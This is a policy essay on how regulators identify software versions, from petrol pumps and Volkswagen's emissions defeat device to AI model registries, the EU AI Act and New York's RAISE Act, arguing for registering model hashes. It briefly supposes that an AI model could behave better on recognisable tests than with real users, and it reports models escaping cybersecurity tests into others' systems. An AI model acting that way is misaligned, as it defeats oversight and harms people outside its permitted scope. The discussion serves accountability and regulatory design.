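The software in a petrol pump converts the flow of fuel into litres and a price, but it may also play advertisements and read loyalty cards. Regulators of measuring instruments are concerned with the litres and the price. They call software "legally relevant" if it affects the measurement or anything else the law controls. If the manufacturer has properly separated the legally relevant software from the rest, it may change the rest without a new approval.

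The advertising program and the legally relevant software may communicate only through a defined interface, which must not let the advertising program alter a measurement or imitate the display of one. Putting the advertisements in another file is not enough to separate them. If the manufacturer hasn't separated the two parts, all the software counts as legally relevant, and a new advertising program is a change to approved software.

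In the EU, the Measuring Instruments Directive requires an instrument to provide its software identification easily and to keep evidence of any intervention for a reasonable period. WELMEC, the association of European authorities for legal measurement, explains how to comply in its Guide 7.2. The previous edition states that WELMEC's guides are purely advisory (WELMEC, 2023), so a manufacturer may choose another solution. The current edition (WELMEC, 2026) takes several definitions from the International Organization of Legal Metrology's (OIML) document D 31, including that of the audit trail, a time-stamped record of events such as software updates and changed settings. The companion Guide 7.1 (WELMEC, 2026) extends the duty of protection beyond the software to the settings, measurement data, results and evidence of interventions.

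Under D 31, the identification must be inseparable from the software, and the instrument must show it on request, during operation or at start-up. An instrument can meet this requirement by computing a checksum of its legally relevant program and displaying it beside the version number. The inspector compares both with the approval certificate. As with slot machines, a fraudulent program could display the expected value, so inspectors also check the physical seals and the audit trail.

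D 31 distinguishes two ways of installing an update. After a verified update, an authorised person has to check the instrument on site before it goes back into use. A traced update needs no visit. The instrument itself checks that the new software is intact and comes from the right source, and records the old and new versions in the audit trail. Either way, the new software has to conform to the approved type, so a petrol pump manufacturer still needs approval for a change to the way the pump calculates litres.

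The authorities don't always insist on identical code, either. The 2008 edition of D 31 set out four levels of conformity between the instruments a manufacturer produces and the type the authority approved. The strictest level requires the whole executable code to be identical, while the loosest allows the code to differ as long as the legally relevant functions match the documentation. According to Metanorma's *6.1 Software*, a sample copy of the OIML rules for load cells (the sensors inside electronic scales), those rules use the loosest level and also allow the manufacturer to imprint the identification on the load cell.

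The loosest level, which accepts a different file with the same function, works for a load cell because an inspector can put known weights on the scale and see whether the readings are right. No comparable test covers everything a language model can do, so an AI regulator could not confirm that a compressed copy of a registered model has the same function as the original.

### Volkswagen: the tested software behaved differently on the road

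All these regimes help an inspector establish that a product has the software its manufacturer declared. Volkswagen's diesel cars had their declared software and still broke the law. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set out the case in a September 2015 notice of violation covering about 482,000 cars from model years 2009 to 2015.

The engine control software detected official emissions tests from the steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. In a laboratory test, the car follows a fixed pattern of speeds on rollers, and nobody turns the steering wheel. When the software detected this pattern, it ran the emission controls fully. On the road it reduced them, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

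An inspector who hashed the engine software in a customer's car and in the test car would have found the same value, and an RXSWIN would have matched too. The approved software contained both ways of running the engine, so Volkswagen did not need to change it after the test. Volkswagen also left the switch between them out of its application to the EPA, although manufacturers must describe any device that reduces the effect of the emission controls.

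Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy by putting measuring equipment in the cars and driving them on ordinary roads. They published their results in May 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled the cars in December for a software update. California's regulator tested the updated cars and found little improvement. Volkswagen admitted to the switch only after regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation. The update would have had a new version number and hash, which an inspector could have used to confirm that owners had received it, but only another road test could show whether it worked.

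An AI model could pick up a similar habit in training without anyone programming a switch. If test questions have a recognisable style, the model may learn to answer them more carefully than it answers ordinary users, and the same registered weights would produce both behaviours. Since 2017 the EU has required on-road emissions tests for new types of car, in addition to the laboratory test. The equivalent for an AI model is to examine its answers to real requests, or to test it with requests that look real.

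### Which regime fits a model that changes every few weeks

A provider that updates its model every three weeks releases about 17 versions a year. If each had needed the FDA's ordinary review in fiscal year 2025, when the standard 510(k) fee was $24,335, the fees would have totaled about $414,000, which is little for a large AI company. The delay would matter far more. The FDA aims to decide within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the company's answers, and in 90 days the provider would finish four more versions. Security fixes would need an emergency route like Nevada's, which would give the provider a strong incentive to label other changes as security fixes.

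The vehicle regime would take up much less of the provider's time. The provider would keep a register of every version and its hash, assess each update itself, and go to the regulator only when an update affected something in the approval. The main expenses would be staff, records and an audit every three years. The weakness is that the regime relies on the provider's own assessment. A car engineer can usually work out whether a new fault message affects the steering, but an AI developer that retrains a model to write better code can't tell without testing whether it has also become better at breaking into computers. EU AI law has to make the same kind of distinction between updates with its concept of substantial modification.

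The rules for measuring instruments, like Nevada's rule for control programs, are a poor fit for model weights. Nobody can divide the weights into legally relevant parts and other parts, so every retraining would count as a change to legally relevant software. The rules fit the software around the model better. A provider could separate the filters and logging from the page layout and billing, and then change the layout and billing freely. It would have to pay once for the separation, and also pay an examiner to confirm that the interface between the two parts worked.

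A predetermined plan suits routine retraining best. The provider and the regulator would agree in advance on the permitted kinds of training, the tests and the required results. An independent evaluator could run the tests so that the provider wasn't judging its own updates. If each round took two weeks, one evaluation team would spend 34 weeks a year on a single provider's model. That is a lot of staff time, but the team could work alongside the development schedule, so updates wouldn't queue for months.

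The plan would have to compare every version with the one the regulator originally approved. If it instead allowed each version to score one percentage point lower than the previous one on a safety test, the model could lose 17 points in a year without breaking the rules. The regulator should also receive each version's hash on the day of release, so that it doesn't have to request hashes from a company under investigation, as a vehicle authority must.

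A plan is harder to write for a general-purpose model than for a program that finds bleeding. The FDA can hold a device to its intended use, and the company can test for that use. People use a chatbot for almost anything, so a retrained version might pass every test in the plan and still have gained an ability that nobody thought to test. The plan could exclude the changes most likely to cause this, such as a much larger training run or access to new tools, and require a full review of versions with those changes.

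## National registries of AI models

Regulators of cars, medical devices and slot machines can consult a list of the products and versions on the market. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, September 2024) proposes that national governments create a similar list of the most powerful AI models. A government agency would keep a confidential database, plus a public page where anyone could check whether a developer had registered a particular model. The proposal would not require licences or tests. A developer would report what it already knew about its model and could then release it.

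### What developers would report

A model would qualify for registration by passing any one of several thresholds. The main ones are 10^26 arithmetic operations in training, 10^14 tokens of training data, and 10^12 weights in active use. A lower threshold of 10^23 operations would apply to models trained mainly on dangerous subjects, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, or shown to help people with them. McKernon and colleagues chose these example figures to exclude every model deployed before January 2024 and include the next generation.

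Developers would register a model before releasing it to the public, whether online or as a download. Earlier registration would give the government more warning, but a developer in the middle of training can't yet report test results or the total amount of computing used, and many models are never released. McKernon and colleagues concede that a model can do harm before its release, for instance if someone steals the weights, but they leave registration during development for later. A model that a company uses only internally would therefore not be registered.

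The developer would report the following:

| Subject | Contents of the entry |
|---|---|
| Company | Legal and trade names, registration number, legal structure, addresses, contacts |
| Model | Family name, a unique name for each version, market status, date of deployment |
| Openness | Licence, and whether users can obtain the weights, training data or source code |
| Size | Total number of weights, to within 10%, and the average number active in use |
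| Training computation | Number of operations, including later fine-tuning, to within 10% |
| Training data | Number of tokens, to within 5%, and types of data |
| Design | General architecture, number and types of layers, kinds of input and output |
| Hardware | Total computing capacity, and the cloud provider if there is one |
| Security | Protection of the weights, training data and source code |
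| Tests | Methods and results of the evaluations the developer has run |
| Use | Main purposes, major alternative uses, links to public documentation |
| Monitoring | What the developer tracks after release, and what triggers a response |

The proposal doesn't include a hash of the weights, either in these fields or elsewhere. The unique version name comes closest, but nobody can compute a name from the files. The numerical fields do little to distinguish similar models. Two checkpoints of the same network have the same number of weights, and a round of fine-tuning that adds 1% to the training computation falls within the 10% margin. A government would learn a good deal about a model from its entry, but couldn't use the entry to recognise the model's files.

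### Families and versions

A separate full entry for every version would mean a lot of paperwork. GPT-3 was a group of 8 models when OpenAI published it, and McKernon and colleagues count at least 50 by 2024. Their solution is modeled on the FDA's, which lets a manufacturer register several strengths of the same drug together. Under their proposal, a developer would group similar models into a family and describe the most capable ones in full.

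A new version would need its own full submission if it exceeded the most capable version in the family by a set margin, for example 20%, in size, training computation, training data or the results of a test for dangerous abilities. It would also need one if it was released more than a set time after the first registration, which the proposal gives as three years in one passage and two in another. For any other new version, the developer would just report its name. The developer would confirm or correct the entry twice a year.

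A company could save work by putting all its models into one family. To discourage this, all members of a family would have to meet the requirements for its most capable member and have the same security measures and level of openness.

The 20% rule is poor at detecting the changes that matter most to an evaluator. Fine-tuning a model takes far less computation than the original training, but McKernon and colleagues point out that it can have a disproportionate effect on behaviour. A developer could fine-tune a model to stop refusing questions about malware without coming near 20% in size, computation or data. The test for dangerous abilities should catch such a version, but McKernon and colleagues acknowledge that reliable tests for such abilities didn't exist in 2024. If the test missed it, the registry would list the version only by name, under the original model's description.

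### Why customers need an identifier they can test

McKernon and colleagues propose enforcing registration mainly through the developers' customers. A business that used a qualifying model would have to verify that the model was registered, much as banks verify their customers' identities, and could be fined if it didn't. Developers that didn't register would also be fined, either daily or as a percentage of annual turnover. The government wouldn't need many inspectors, because businesses with a lot to lose, such as phone manufacturers, would insist that their AI suppliers guarantee registration in their contracts.

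The agency would assign each registered model a unique identifier and give its developer a digital certificate and a logo to display. The proposal compares these to the padlock that web browsers show for secure sites. But a browser accepts a site's certificate only after the server proves it holds the matching secret key, so a fraudster who copies the certificate without the key fails the check. Nothing comparable ties an AI model's identifier to its weights. A reseller could attach a genuine identifier to any set of files, and a customer who looked it up would find a valid entry.

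If the public part of the registry included a hash of each model, customers who run a model on their own machines could hash the files they received and look for a match to confirm that they have the registered model. Customers of a hosted model would need attestation or another check on the deployed model. Failing that, they could ask the provider for a signed statement of the hash of the model it serves, which would at least be useful in court if it turned out to be false.

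The duty to register also applies only to models above the thresholds, and the figures that show whether a model exceeds them are confidential. A customer who finds no entry can't tell whether the model is too small to require registration or the developer has broken the law. McKernon and colleagues expect developers to reassure their large customers that a model is registered or demonstrably exempt. Small customers have less leverage to get this assurance. The agency could help by also listing models it has confirmed are exempt.

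### The registers that governments have set up

China announced a national algorithm registry in 2021 and has since extended it. According to McKernon and colleagues, it covers algorithms that generate content or that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Within ten days of publishing an algorithm, the provider reports its own name, the algorithm's field of application and a self-assessment. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, publishes lists of generative AI services offered to the public, with the company, the model's name and a filing number.

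Chinese apps that use one of these models have to display its name and number. This resembles the duty that McKernon and colleagues want to impose on customers, and has the same weakness, since an app can display one model's number and use another. The number is still useful for the registry's main purpose, which McKernon and colleagues describe as managing the effect of generative AI on public opinion, because authorities who object to something a chatbot publishes mostly need to know which company to contact.

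The EU AI Act provides for a database of high-risk systems, which include AI used in critical infrastructure, education, law enforcement and migration. McKernon and colleagues call it primarily a contact directory. Besides contact details, Annex VIII of the Act requires the provider to give the system's trade name, intended purpose and market status, and any other unambiguous reference that makes the system traceable. A provider could enter a hash as that reference, but a product number would also meet the requirement.

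An entry in the EU database describes a whole product, such as a program that ranks job applicants. Two competing programs might use the same general-purpose model, and nobody could tell from their trade names. Developers of general-purpose models have a separate documentation form, which doesn't go into this database.

New York will register companies under its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act requires "large frontier developers" to register, meaning companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and whose group had over $500 million in revenue the year before. The state opened its registration portal on 10 November, according to Infobae's *Nueva York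 exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* gives 1 January as the registration deadline.

The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, requires a company to file a disclosure statement with its names, addresses, major owners and three contacts, but not the name of any model. The company must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes or the model gets a new owner. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services publishes a list of the companies that have filed. The office can also require other information in the statement, so it could probably ask for model names or hashes without a new law.

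A developer must publish a transparency report on its own website before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must give the model's release date, languages, kinds of output, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators were involved. The bill doesn't require these reports to include a version number or a hash, and it lets each large developer describe in its own safety framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial. A company could therefore replace a model's weights several times without publishing a new report.

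Identifying the checkpoint matters most after an accident. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the office within 72 hours. The bill requires the reporting form to cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use, but not which checkpoint was involved. McKernon and colleagues hoped that a registry would let governments match incidents to models. Under the bill, an official in New York could match an incident to a company, but would have to ask the company which weights had been running.

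The penalty for not filing a disclosure statement is $1,000 a day, after notice and a hearing, on top of any other penalty under the Act. That comes to $365,000 a year, less than 0.1% of revenue for even the smallest company covered. McKernon and colleagues cite EU data protection law, which allows fines of up to 4% of annual revenue, or $20 million for the same company. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a state spokesperson declined to explain how New York would act against companies that don't register.

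| Register | Company | Product or service | Model name | Exact checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal by McKernon and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes, for each version | No |
| China's filings | Yes | Yes | Yes, for generative AI | No |
| EU high-risk database | Yes | Yes | Not required | Not required |
| New York's disclosure statement | Yes | No | No | No |

More registers would make the missing identifier a bigger problem. McKernon and colleagues want countries to recognise each other's registrations. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that US states exchange confidential safety reports over an existing platform for financial regulators. If officials in two states each had a report on "the June version" of a model, they would want to know whether both reports described the same weights. They could check by comparing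 hashes if both reports included one in the same format.

### Signatures and public logs

Software companies have already built much of what such a registry would need. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group within the Linux Foundation, released version 1.0 of a tool for signing AI models in April 2025. The tool lists the hashes of a model's files and signs the list with the developer's secret key. A user who downloads the model can recompute the hashes and check the signature with the matching public key.

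The main difficulty is managing the keys, because users have to find out which public key belongs to which developer, and developers have to protect their secret keys from theft for years. Sigstore, another OpenSSF project, avoids these problems with short-lived keys. The developer logs in with an existing account, such as a work email address, and Sigstore issues a certificate that ties a new key to that account for ten minutes. The developer's computer signs the list and discards the key, and a record of the signature goes into a public log.

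The log's operator can add entries but can't quietly change or delete old ones. The software hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one top hash remains. New entries change this top hash, so the operator must prove to anyone who kept an earlier one that the longer log still contains the old entries unaltered. These proofs are small. To show that one entry is in a log of a billion, the operator supplies about 30 hashes, or roughly a kilobyte.

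A log like this would give an AI registry dates that a developer couldn't falsify afterwards. A company could also watch the log for signatures in its own name to discover whether somebody had broken into its account. But everybody else can watch the log too, so a developer that doesn't want its competitors to know when it has finished a model would have to sign it privately or wait until the release.

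A valid signature shows who vouched for a file, but not whether the model is safe or whether the provider is running that model. Signatures also remain valid after a developer withdraws a flawed version, so users would still need the registry's market status field. An evaluator could sign a second statement containing the model's hash and the test results. Customers would then know who vouched for the results and which files they cover, but they would still have to decide whether to trust the evaluator.

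### A sample entry

Suppose a company called Example Labs registers a family of models named Heron, in which each version has 400 billion weights. The table shows part of the entry, with three columns that the 2024 proposal lacks: the hash of each version's files (invented and shortened here), the version each was made from, and whether an outside evaluator has tested those files.

| Version | Change | Training operations | Hash | Made from | Tested |
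|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heron 1.0 | Original release | 2.0 × 10^26 | 4a7f | – | Yes |
| Heron 1.1 | More training on code | 2.2 × 10^26 | c350 | 4a7f | No |
| Heron 1.2 | More training on science | 2.6 × 10^26 | 81de | c350 | Yes |
| Heron 1.2 Lite | 1.2 compressed to four bits per weight | 2.6 × 10^26 | 27b9 | 81de | No |

Heron 1.0 needs a full submission. Heron 1.1 took 10% more computing, so Example Labs only has to report its name. Heron 1.2 took 30% more computing than 1.0, the last version with a full submission, but only 18% more than 1.1. The proposal compares a new version with the most capable earlier one, so Example Labs would only have to report 1.2's name. If it kept adding 18% with each version, it could more than double the training computation in five versions without another full submission, unless the time limit came first. An agency could prevent this by comparing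 each new version with the last one that had a full submission.

The compressed version doesn't exceed Heron 1.2 in anything, so it too needs only a name. Its files take up about 200 gigabytes, compared with 800 for the original, which uses two bytes per weight. A customer who paid for Heron 1.2, hashed the delivered files and got 27b9 would know that the supplier had sent the compressed version, which no outside evaluator had tested. Under the 2024 proposal, the same customer would learn from the public page only that Heron was registered.

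The hashes don't prove that the "made from" column is true. Example Labs could enter an unrelated model as a compressed copy of 1.2. An inspector with both sets of files could repeat the compression and see whether it produced 27b9, provided the process was deterministic. Further training is much harder to repeat, so the agency would mostly have to trust the company about 1.1 and 1.2.

An agency would also want to know when each version was in service and which product names the company offered it under. Someone investigating a bad answer from last April could then at least narrow the source down to the one or two checkpoints the company said it was running at the time.

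### Burden, leaks, stale entries and copies

Developers may object to the work of registering their models. McKernon and colleagues reply that most of the information already exists and that a family of models needs few full submissions. They rejected the quarterly reports that the US Commerce Department proposed in September 2024, arguing that these would put constant pressure on developers and reveal little more about safety. Including a hash would add little work. Customers might have more reason to object, because many more companies use these models than develop them.

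Leaks are a more serious objection. A thief who copied the registry could learn how a company protects its weights and which dangerous abilities its tests had found. McKernon and colleagues acknowledge that governments can fail to keep secrets, citing the theft of 22.1 million records from the US Office of Personnel Management, disclosed in 2015. They propose restricting access to approved officials and securing the database. Their more convincing proposal is that developers wouldn't report the most sensitive details, such as the locations of data centres or the precise configuration of a network. A stolen hash would do little damage, because nobody can reconstruct the weights from it. But a series of dated hashes would reveal how often a company updates its model, which may be a reason to keep the hashes of closed models out of the public part of the registry.

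Entries also go out of date. McKernon and colleagues chose two confirmations a year because they thought a yearly one would leave the registry outdated part of the time. A provider with a new version every three weeks would still release eight or nine between confirmations. It would have to report each version's name before deployment, so the list of versions would be current even if the description below it was of an older model. If the registry included hashes, the agency would also have to post each new one before the release, or customers would get the same false mismatches as inspectors of newly patched voting machines.

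Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are the hardest case for a registry. The proposal requires developers to report which parts of a model are open, because nobody can recall the copies once they are downloaded. McKernon and colleagues expect governments to demand stricter safety checks before such a release, and acknowledge that others see openness as an advantage because outsiders can examine the model. Their registry has no means of tracking the copies. A public hash would identify unaltered copies, but fine-tuning a copy changes its hash. In New York, a small firm that fine-tunes a copy with little computing of its own does not have to file a disclosure statement. Its altered copy could therefore circulate without an entry in any registry, even if the original developer's entry was accurate.

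## Model documentation under the EU AI Act

None of the government registers in the previous section records the exact checkpoint of a model. The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models come closer, because the standard form for documenting them has a field where the provider can enter a hash. But a provider that offers its model as an online service can enter a web address instead.

### What providers must document

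A general-purpose model, such as one behind a chatbot, can do many different tasks. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language, or images or video from text.

According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, which gives the Act's text as amended in July 2026, the provider of such a model must keep technical documentation up to date and supply it on request to national authorities and the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models. The provider must also document the model for "downstream providers", meaning companies that build it into their own products.

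Annex XI requires the technical documentation to include at least the model's intended tasks, release date, means of distribution, architecture, number of weights and licence, and a description of its training, with the data, computation and energy used. Providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10^25 operations, must add their evaluation methods and results. Annex XI doesn't mention a hash or a version number.

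The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, contains the more detailed requirements. Providers can rely on it to show that they comply with Article 53, and those that don't sign it have to demonstrate compliance to the Commission by other means.

### The "Model authenticity" field

The code includes a *Model Documentation Form*. Signatories must record all the information it lists, but they may use a different layout. The "Model authenticity" field is for evidence of the model's provenance and authenticity, "where available". The form's two examples are a secure hash, if the provider distributes binaries (the model's files), and the endpoint address, if the model is a service.

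A hash identifies a set of files. An address, together with its server's security certificate, can show that answers come from the company's own service, but not which weights produced them. The form also doesn't specify a hash function, file format or file order, so two companies distributing identical weights could enter different hashes.

Only the AI Office and national authorities may receive this field, and only on request. National authorities must make their requests through the AI Office. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, and must be limited to what is strictly necessary for the task. Article 78 of the Act requires recipients to keep the information confidential.

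Downstream providers receive the model's name and a list of its public versions without having to ask, but not the authenticity field, even though they often have the files to check. A bank that runs a licensed model on its own servers could hash the files in an afternoon, but it would have to get the reference hash elsewhere, such as from the developer's download page.

The hash example also doesn't cover many of the models that people can download, because Article 53 exempts models released under a free and open-source licence from both documentation duties unless they carry systemic risk. The field still applies to the largest open models, to files that a company delivers to paying customers, and to downloadable models whose licences the Commission doesn't consider open. One example in the guidelines is a licence that requires a separate agreement from companies with more than a certain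 number of users.

### A new checkpoint behind the same address

Suppose Example Labs, the invented company from the previous section, offers Heron 1.2 as a hosted service. In May it trains the model further on code, using 10^24 operations, and serves the new checkpoint at the same address and under the same name. The table compares the form before and after the change.

| Field | April | June |
|---|---|---|
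| Name and latest public version | Heron 1.2 | Heron 1.2 |
| Model authenticity | Service address | Same address |
| Date of first release | Original date | Same date |
| Number of weights | 4.0 × 10^11 | 4.0 × 10^11 |
| Training computation | 2.6 × 10^26 | 2.6 × 10^26 |
| Description of training | Original text | Perhaps a new sentence about code |
| *Hash of the weights (not on the form)* | *81de* | *f06b* |

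The computation has risen to 2.61 × 10^26 operations, but the entry in the AI Office's copy needs only two significant figures, so Example Labs could use about 4 × 10^24 more operations before having to change it. That is about 40 times the computation that the Commission takes as a sign of a general-purpose model.

The code's *Transparency Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute hosts online, requires signatories to update their documentation for relevant changes, including those in new versions of the same model, and to keep old editions until ten years after the model went on the market. If Example Labs did this, an official who compared the April and June editions of the form would see a new document date and number, and might read that the company had trained Heron further on code.

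The official wouldn't learn what day the new checkpoint began serving users, or whether the old one was still serving some of them. Signatories answer requests with the most up-to-date information, so the official would also have to know to ask for the April edition. If Example Labs decided that the extra training wasn't a relevant change, there would be no June edition to compare.

If Example Labs distributed Heron's files instead, the authenticity field would contain 81de in April and should contain f06b in June. An official with a copy of the files could then check which edition of the form described them.

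### One legal model, many hashes

In EU law both checkpoints are the same model, so Example Labs would not necessarily be hiding anything by keeping the same entry. Under the guidelines, a model's life cycle begins with its large pre-training run, the long first stage of training that gives the model its general abilities, and includes anything the provider later does to the model, before or after release. The Commission explains that it prefers a broad definition because compression, merging of weights and distillation (training one model on another's outputs) make it hard to say where one model ends and another begins.

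If Heron 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.2 Lite all came from one pre-training run, they would be one legal model with four hashes, and the new checkpoint would add a fifth. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), further development by the original provider never creates a new model, however much computing it takes. A model can enter the Commission's records before it has finished weights to hash, because the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that training will exceed 10^25 operations.

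Under a separate rule for changes made by others, a company that modifies another's model becomes the provider of a new one if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative threshold is more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. For Heron 1.2, that would be about 8.7 × 10^25 operations. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10^25, or 3.3 × 10^24, about 26 times lower than the Heron 1.2 threshold. Downstream companies may well be in this position, since the documentation form reserves the computation figure for authorities.

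Computation is a poor measure of how much a model has changed, as McKernon and colleagues pointed out about fine-tuning. The law firm commentary *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that institutions have fine-tuned open models with modest data and far less than a third of the original model's training computation, and quickly changed what the models could do. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach its threshold and says it may revise the approach.

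The broad definition makes it harder for a provider to evade a withdrawal order. If each checkpoint were a separate legal model, the provider could escape the order by changing a few weights and calling the result a new model. Under the guidelines, the order can cover everything the provider has made from the same pre-training run. But the legal name does not show an official which weights gave a particular answer. The UN vehicle rules cover both kinds of identity by requiring the manufacturer to keep a register of checksums or hashes for each RXSWIN. The EU form includes an equivalent of the RXSWIN but no such register.

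The guidelines aren't binding on providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The definition also affects deadlines. Providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to EUbusiness. If a checkpoint released in 2026 is legally the same model as one sold in early 2025, its provider could claim the 2027 deadline.

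### When a Model Report needs an update

The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets further duties for providers of models with systemic risk. Signatories must give the AI Office a Model Report by the time they put such a model on the market. In it, the provider explains why it considers the risks acceptable, gives the evaluation results and describes the versions on the market or in use, with any differences in their risks and safeguards. The words "in use" could cover versions that only the company's own staff can access, which are not in the documentation form's list of public versions.

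The provider must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the risks. The code's examples include:

- a material change in what the model can or tends to do, for instance through further training, new tools or more computing per answer
- a material change in how people use the model or build it into other systems
- a serious incident or near miss involving this model or a similar one
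- new evidence that the original evaluations were inaccurate

A provider that deliberately causes such a change and plans to release it must finish a full risk assessment and the updated report before the release. The provider must give the AI Office access to an updated report within five business days. The AI Office can allow up to 15 business days if it considers the provider to be acting in good faith and the provider sends an interim report without delay.

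Providers must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip an update if the model's capabilities and tendencies haven't changed, if they will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model that has already been assessed.

The procedure for updating Heron depends on how Example Labs classifies the extra training on code. If the company finds that the new checkpoint is materially better at breaking into computers, it must complete the assessment before putting the checkpoint into service. If it finds only that the model writes tidier programs, it can make the change at once and describe it in the next six-monthly update. The provider makes the first judgment itself, as a car manufacturer does under the UN regulation, and the AI Office may not learn of a mistake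 until after the release.

An updated report includes a changelog with a version number and a date, but these refer to the report, not the weights. The report must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office could send the same inputs to the public service, but differences between the answers would prove little, because model outputs are usually partly random. The code doesn't require a hash of the evaluated checkpoint, which would link the results more firmly to the files that produced them. The code's rules on serious incidents have the same gap, since the provider must identify "the model involved", which under the life-cycle definition could mean any of Heron's checkpoints.

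### What the Commission can demand, and what it has done

The AI Office could fill many of these gaps by requesting information from providers. Article 91 allows the Commission to request a provider's documentation and any additional information it needs to assess compliance. The request must specify what the Commission wants, why, and by when. The Commission could therefore ask Example Labs for the hash of every Heron checkpoint in service since January and the dates each was in service.

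But the company would be assembling this list after the event. It could hash the checkpoints it had kept, but the code requires it to keep old documentation, not old weights. If Example Labs had deleted the April checkpoint without recording its hash, nobody could compute it afterwards. Even if the company produced a file and said it was the April checkpoint, the AI Office would have no earlier hash to compare it with. A provider that submitted each hash on the day of release couldn't later substitute a better-behaved checkpoint.

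Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, either when the information it has received is insufficient to assess compliance or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission can require access through the model's programming interface or by other technical means, including the source code. The article doesn't expressly mention weights. If the experts use only the interface, they can test only what the provider is running at the time. To test an earlier checkpoint, they would need the provider to restore it, and a way to check that it had restored the right one.

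If a provider refuses access or gives false information, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that the Commission could not use its powers until 2 August 2026.

The AI Office quickly used the first of these powers, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August, the lawyer Mätzler reported in December in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. The Office also appointed a lead scientific adviser to help test models.

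By 11 September, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had broken out of cybersecurity tests and into other organisations' systems. Asked that day about OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, adds that the Commission declined to comment on which model versions were available in the EU. It may have known and preferred not to say, but to recall a model, it would have to establish which versions were in service.

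In October the Commission confirmed that it had sent requests to both companies. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, citing Euronews, says the Commission had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. The Commission sent more questions on 6 November. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, as saying that the earlier requests to the largest companies had concerned outside testing and monitoring after release. The new questions were about the incidents, including how many there had been, which had happened in Europe and which models had caused them.

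The companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but three months after its powers took effect, the Commission still had to ask which models were involved. Virkkunen said that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and that companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing. A register of hashes would have given the companies and the AI Office an unambiguous way to name the checkpoint involved in each incident, provided that the companies' logs recorded which checkpoint had been running. It would not have shown how many incidents there had been.

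Virkkunen said that requests for information were the usual first step and that the Commission could also open investigations, which suggests that it hadn't yet formally opened one. The AI Office was still analysing the answers to its first round of questions.

It is also unclear whether the Act covers these incidents, because it generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official saying that the rules don't apply during testing, but do apply if a model escapes from the test environment and affects the EU market. The Commission could also argue from the life-cycle definition. If the checkpoint in the test came from the same pre-training run as a model already on sale, the two are legally one model, and the provider has to manage its risks throughout development.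 The Commission would have to show that the checkpoint came from that run, which it can't do with a hash.

### Versions and substantial changes in high-risk systems

The Act is stricter about versions for high-risk systems, the whole products that go into the EU database described earlier. Annex IV requires a system's documentation to give its version and explain how it relates to earlier ones. It also requires the versions of relevant software, dated and signed test reports, and a description of the changes the provider makes during the system's life. An investigator would at least have a dated sequence of versions to work from, although Annex IV doesn't require a hash.

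Under the Act, a "substantial modification" to a system requires a new conformity assessment, the procedure by which the provider establishes that the system meets the Act's requirements. A change is a substantial modification if it is made after the system has gone on the market, wasn't planned for in the original assessment, and either affects the system's compliance or changes the purpose for which it was assessed. For systems that continue to learn, the provider can describe future changes in advance, and these then don't count as substantial. This is similar to the FDA's predetermined change control plan. If another company makes a substantial modification, it takes over the provider's duties.

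These rules don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments adopted in 2026, moved the start date for uses such as hiring and education from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It also moved the date for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as lifts, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

Both sets of rules apply when a high-risk product contains a general-purpose model. Suppose a company sells a program that ranks job applicants by sending their applications to the hosted Heron service. In April, the company tested version 3.2 on 1,000 old applications and documented the results. When Example Labs changes Heron's checkpoint in May, the program's code and version number stay the same, but the program shortlists different people.

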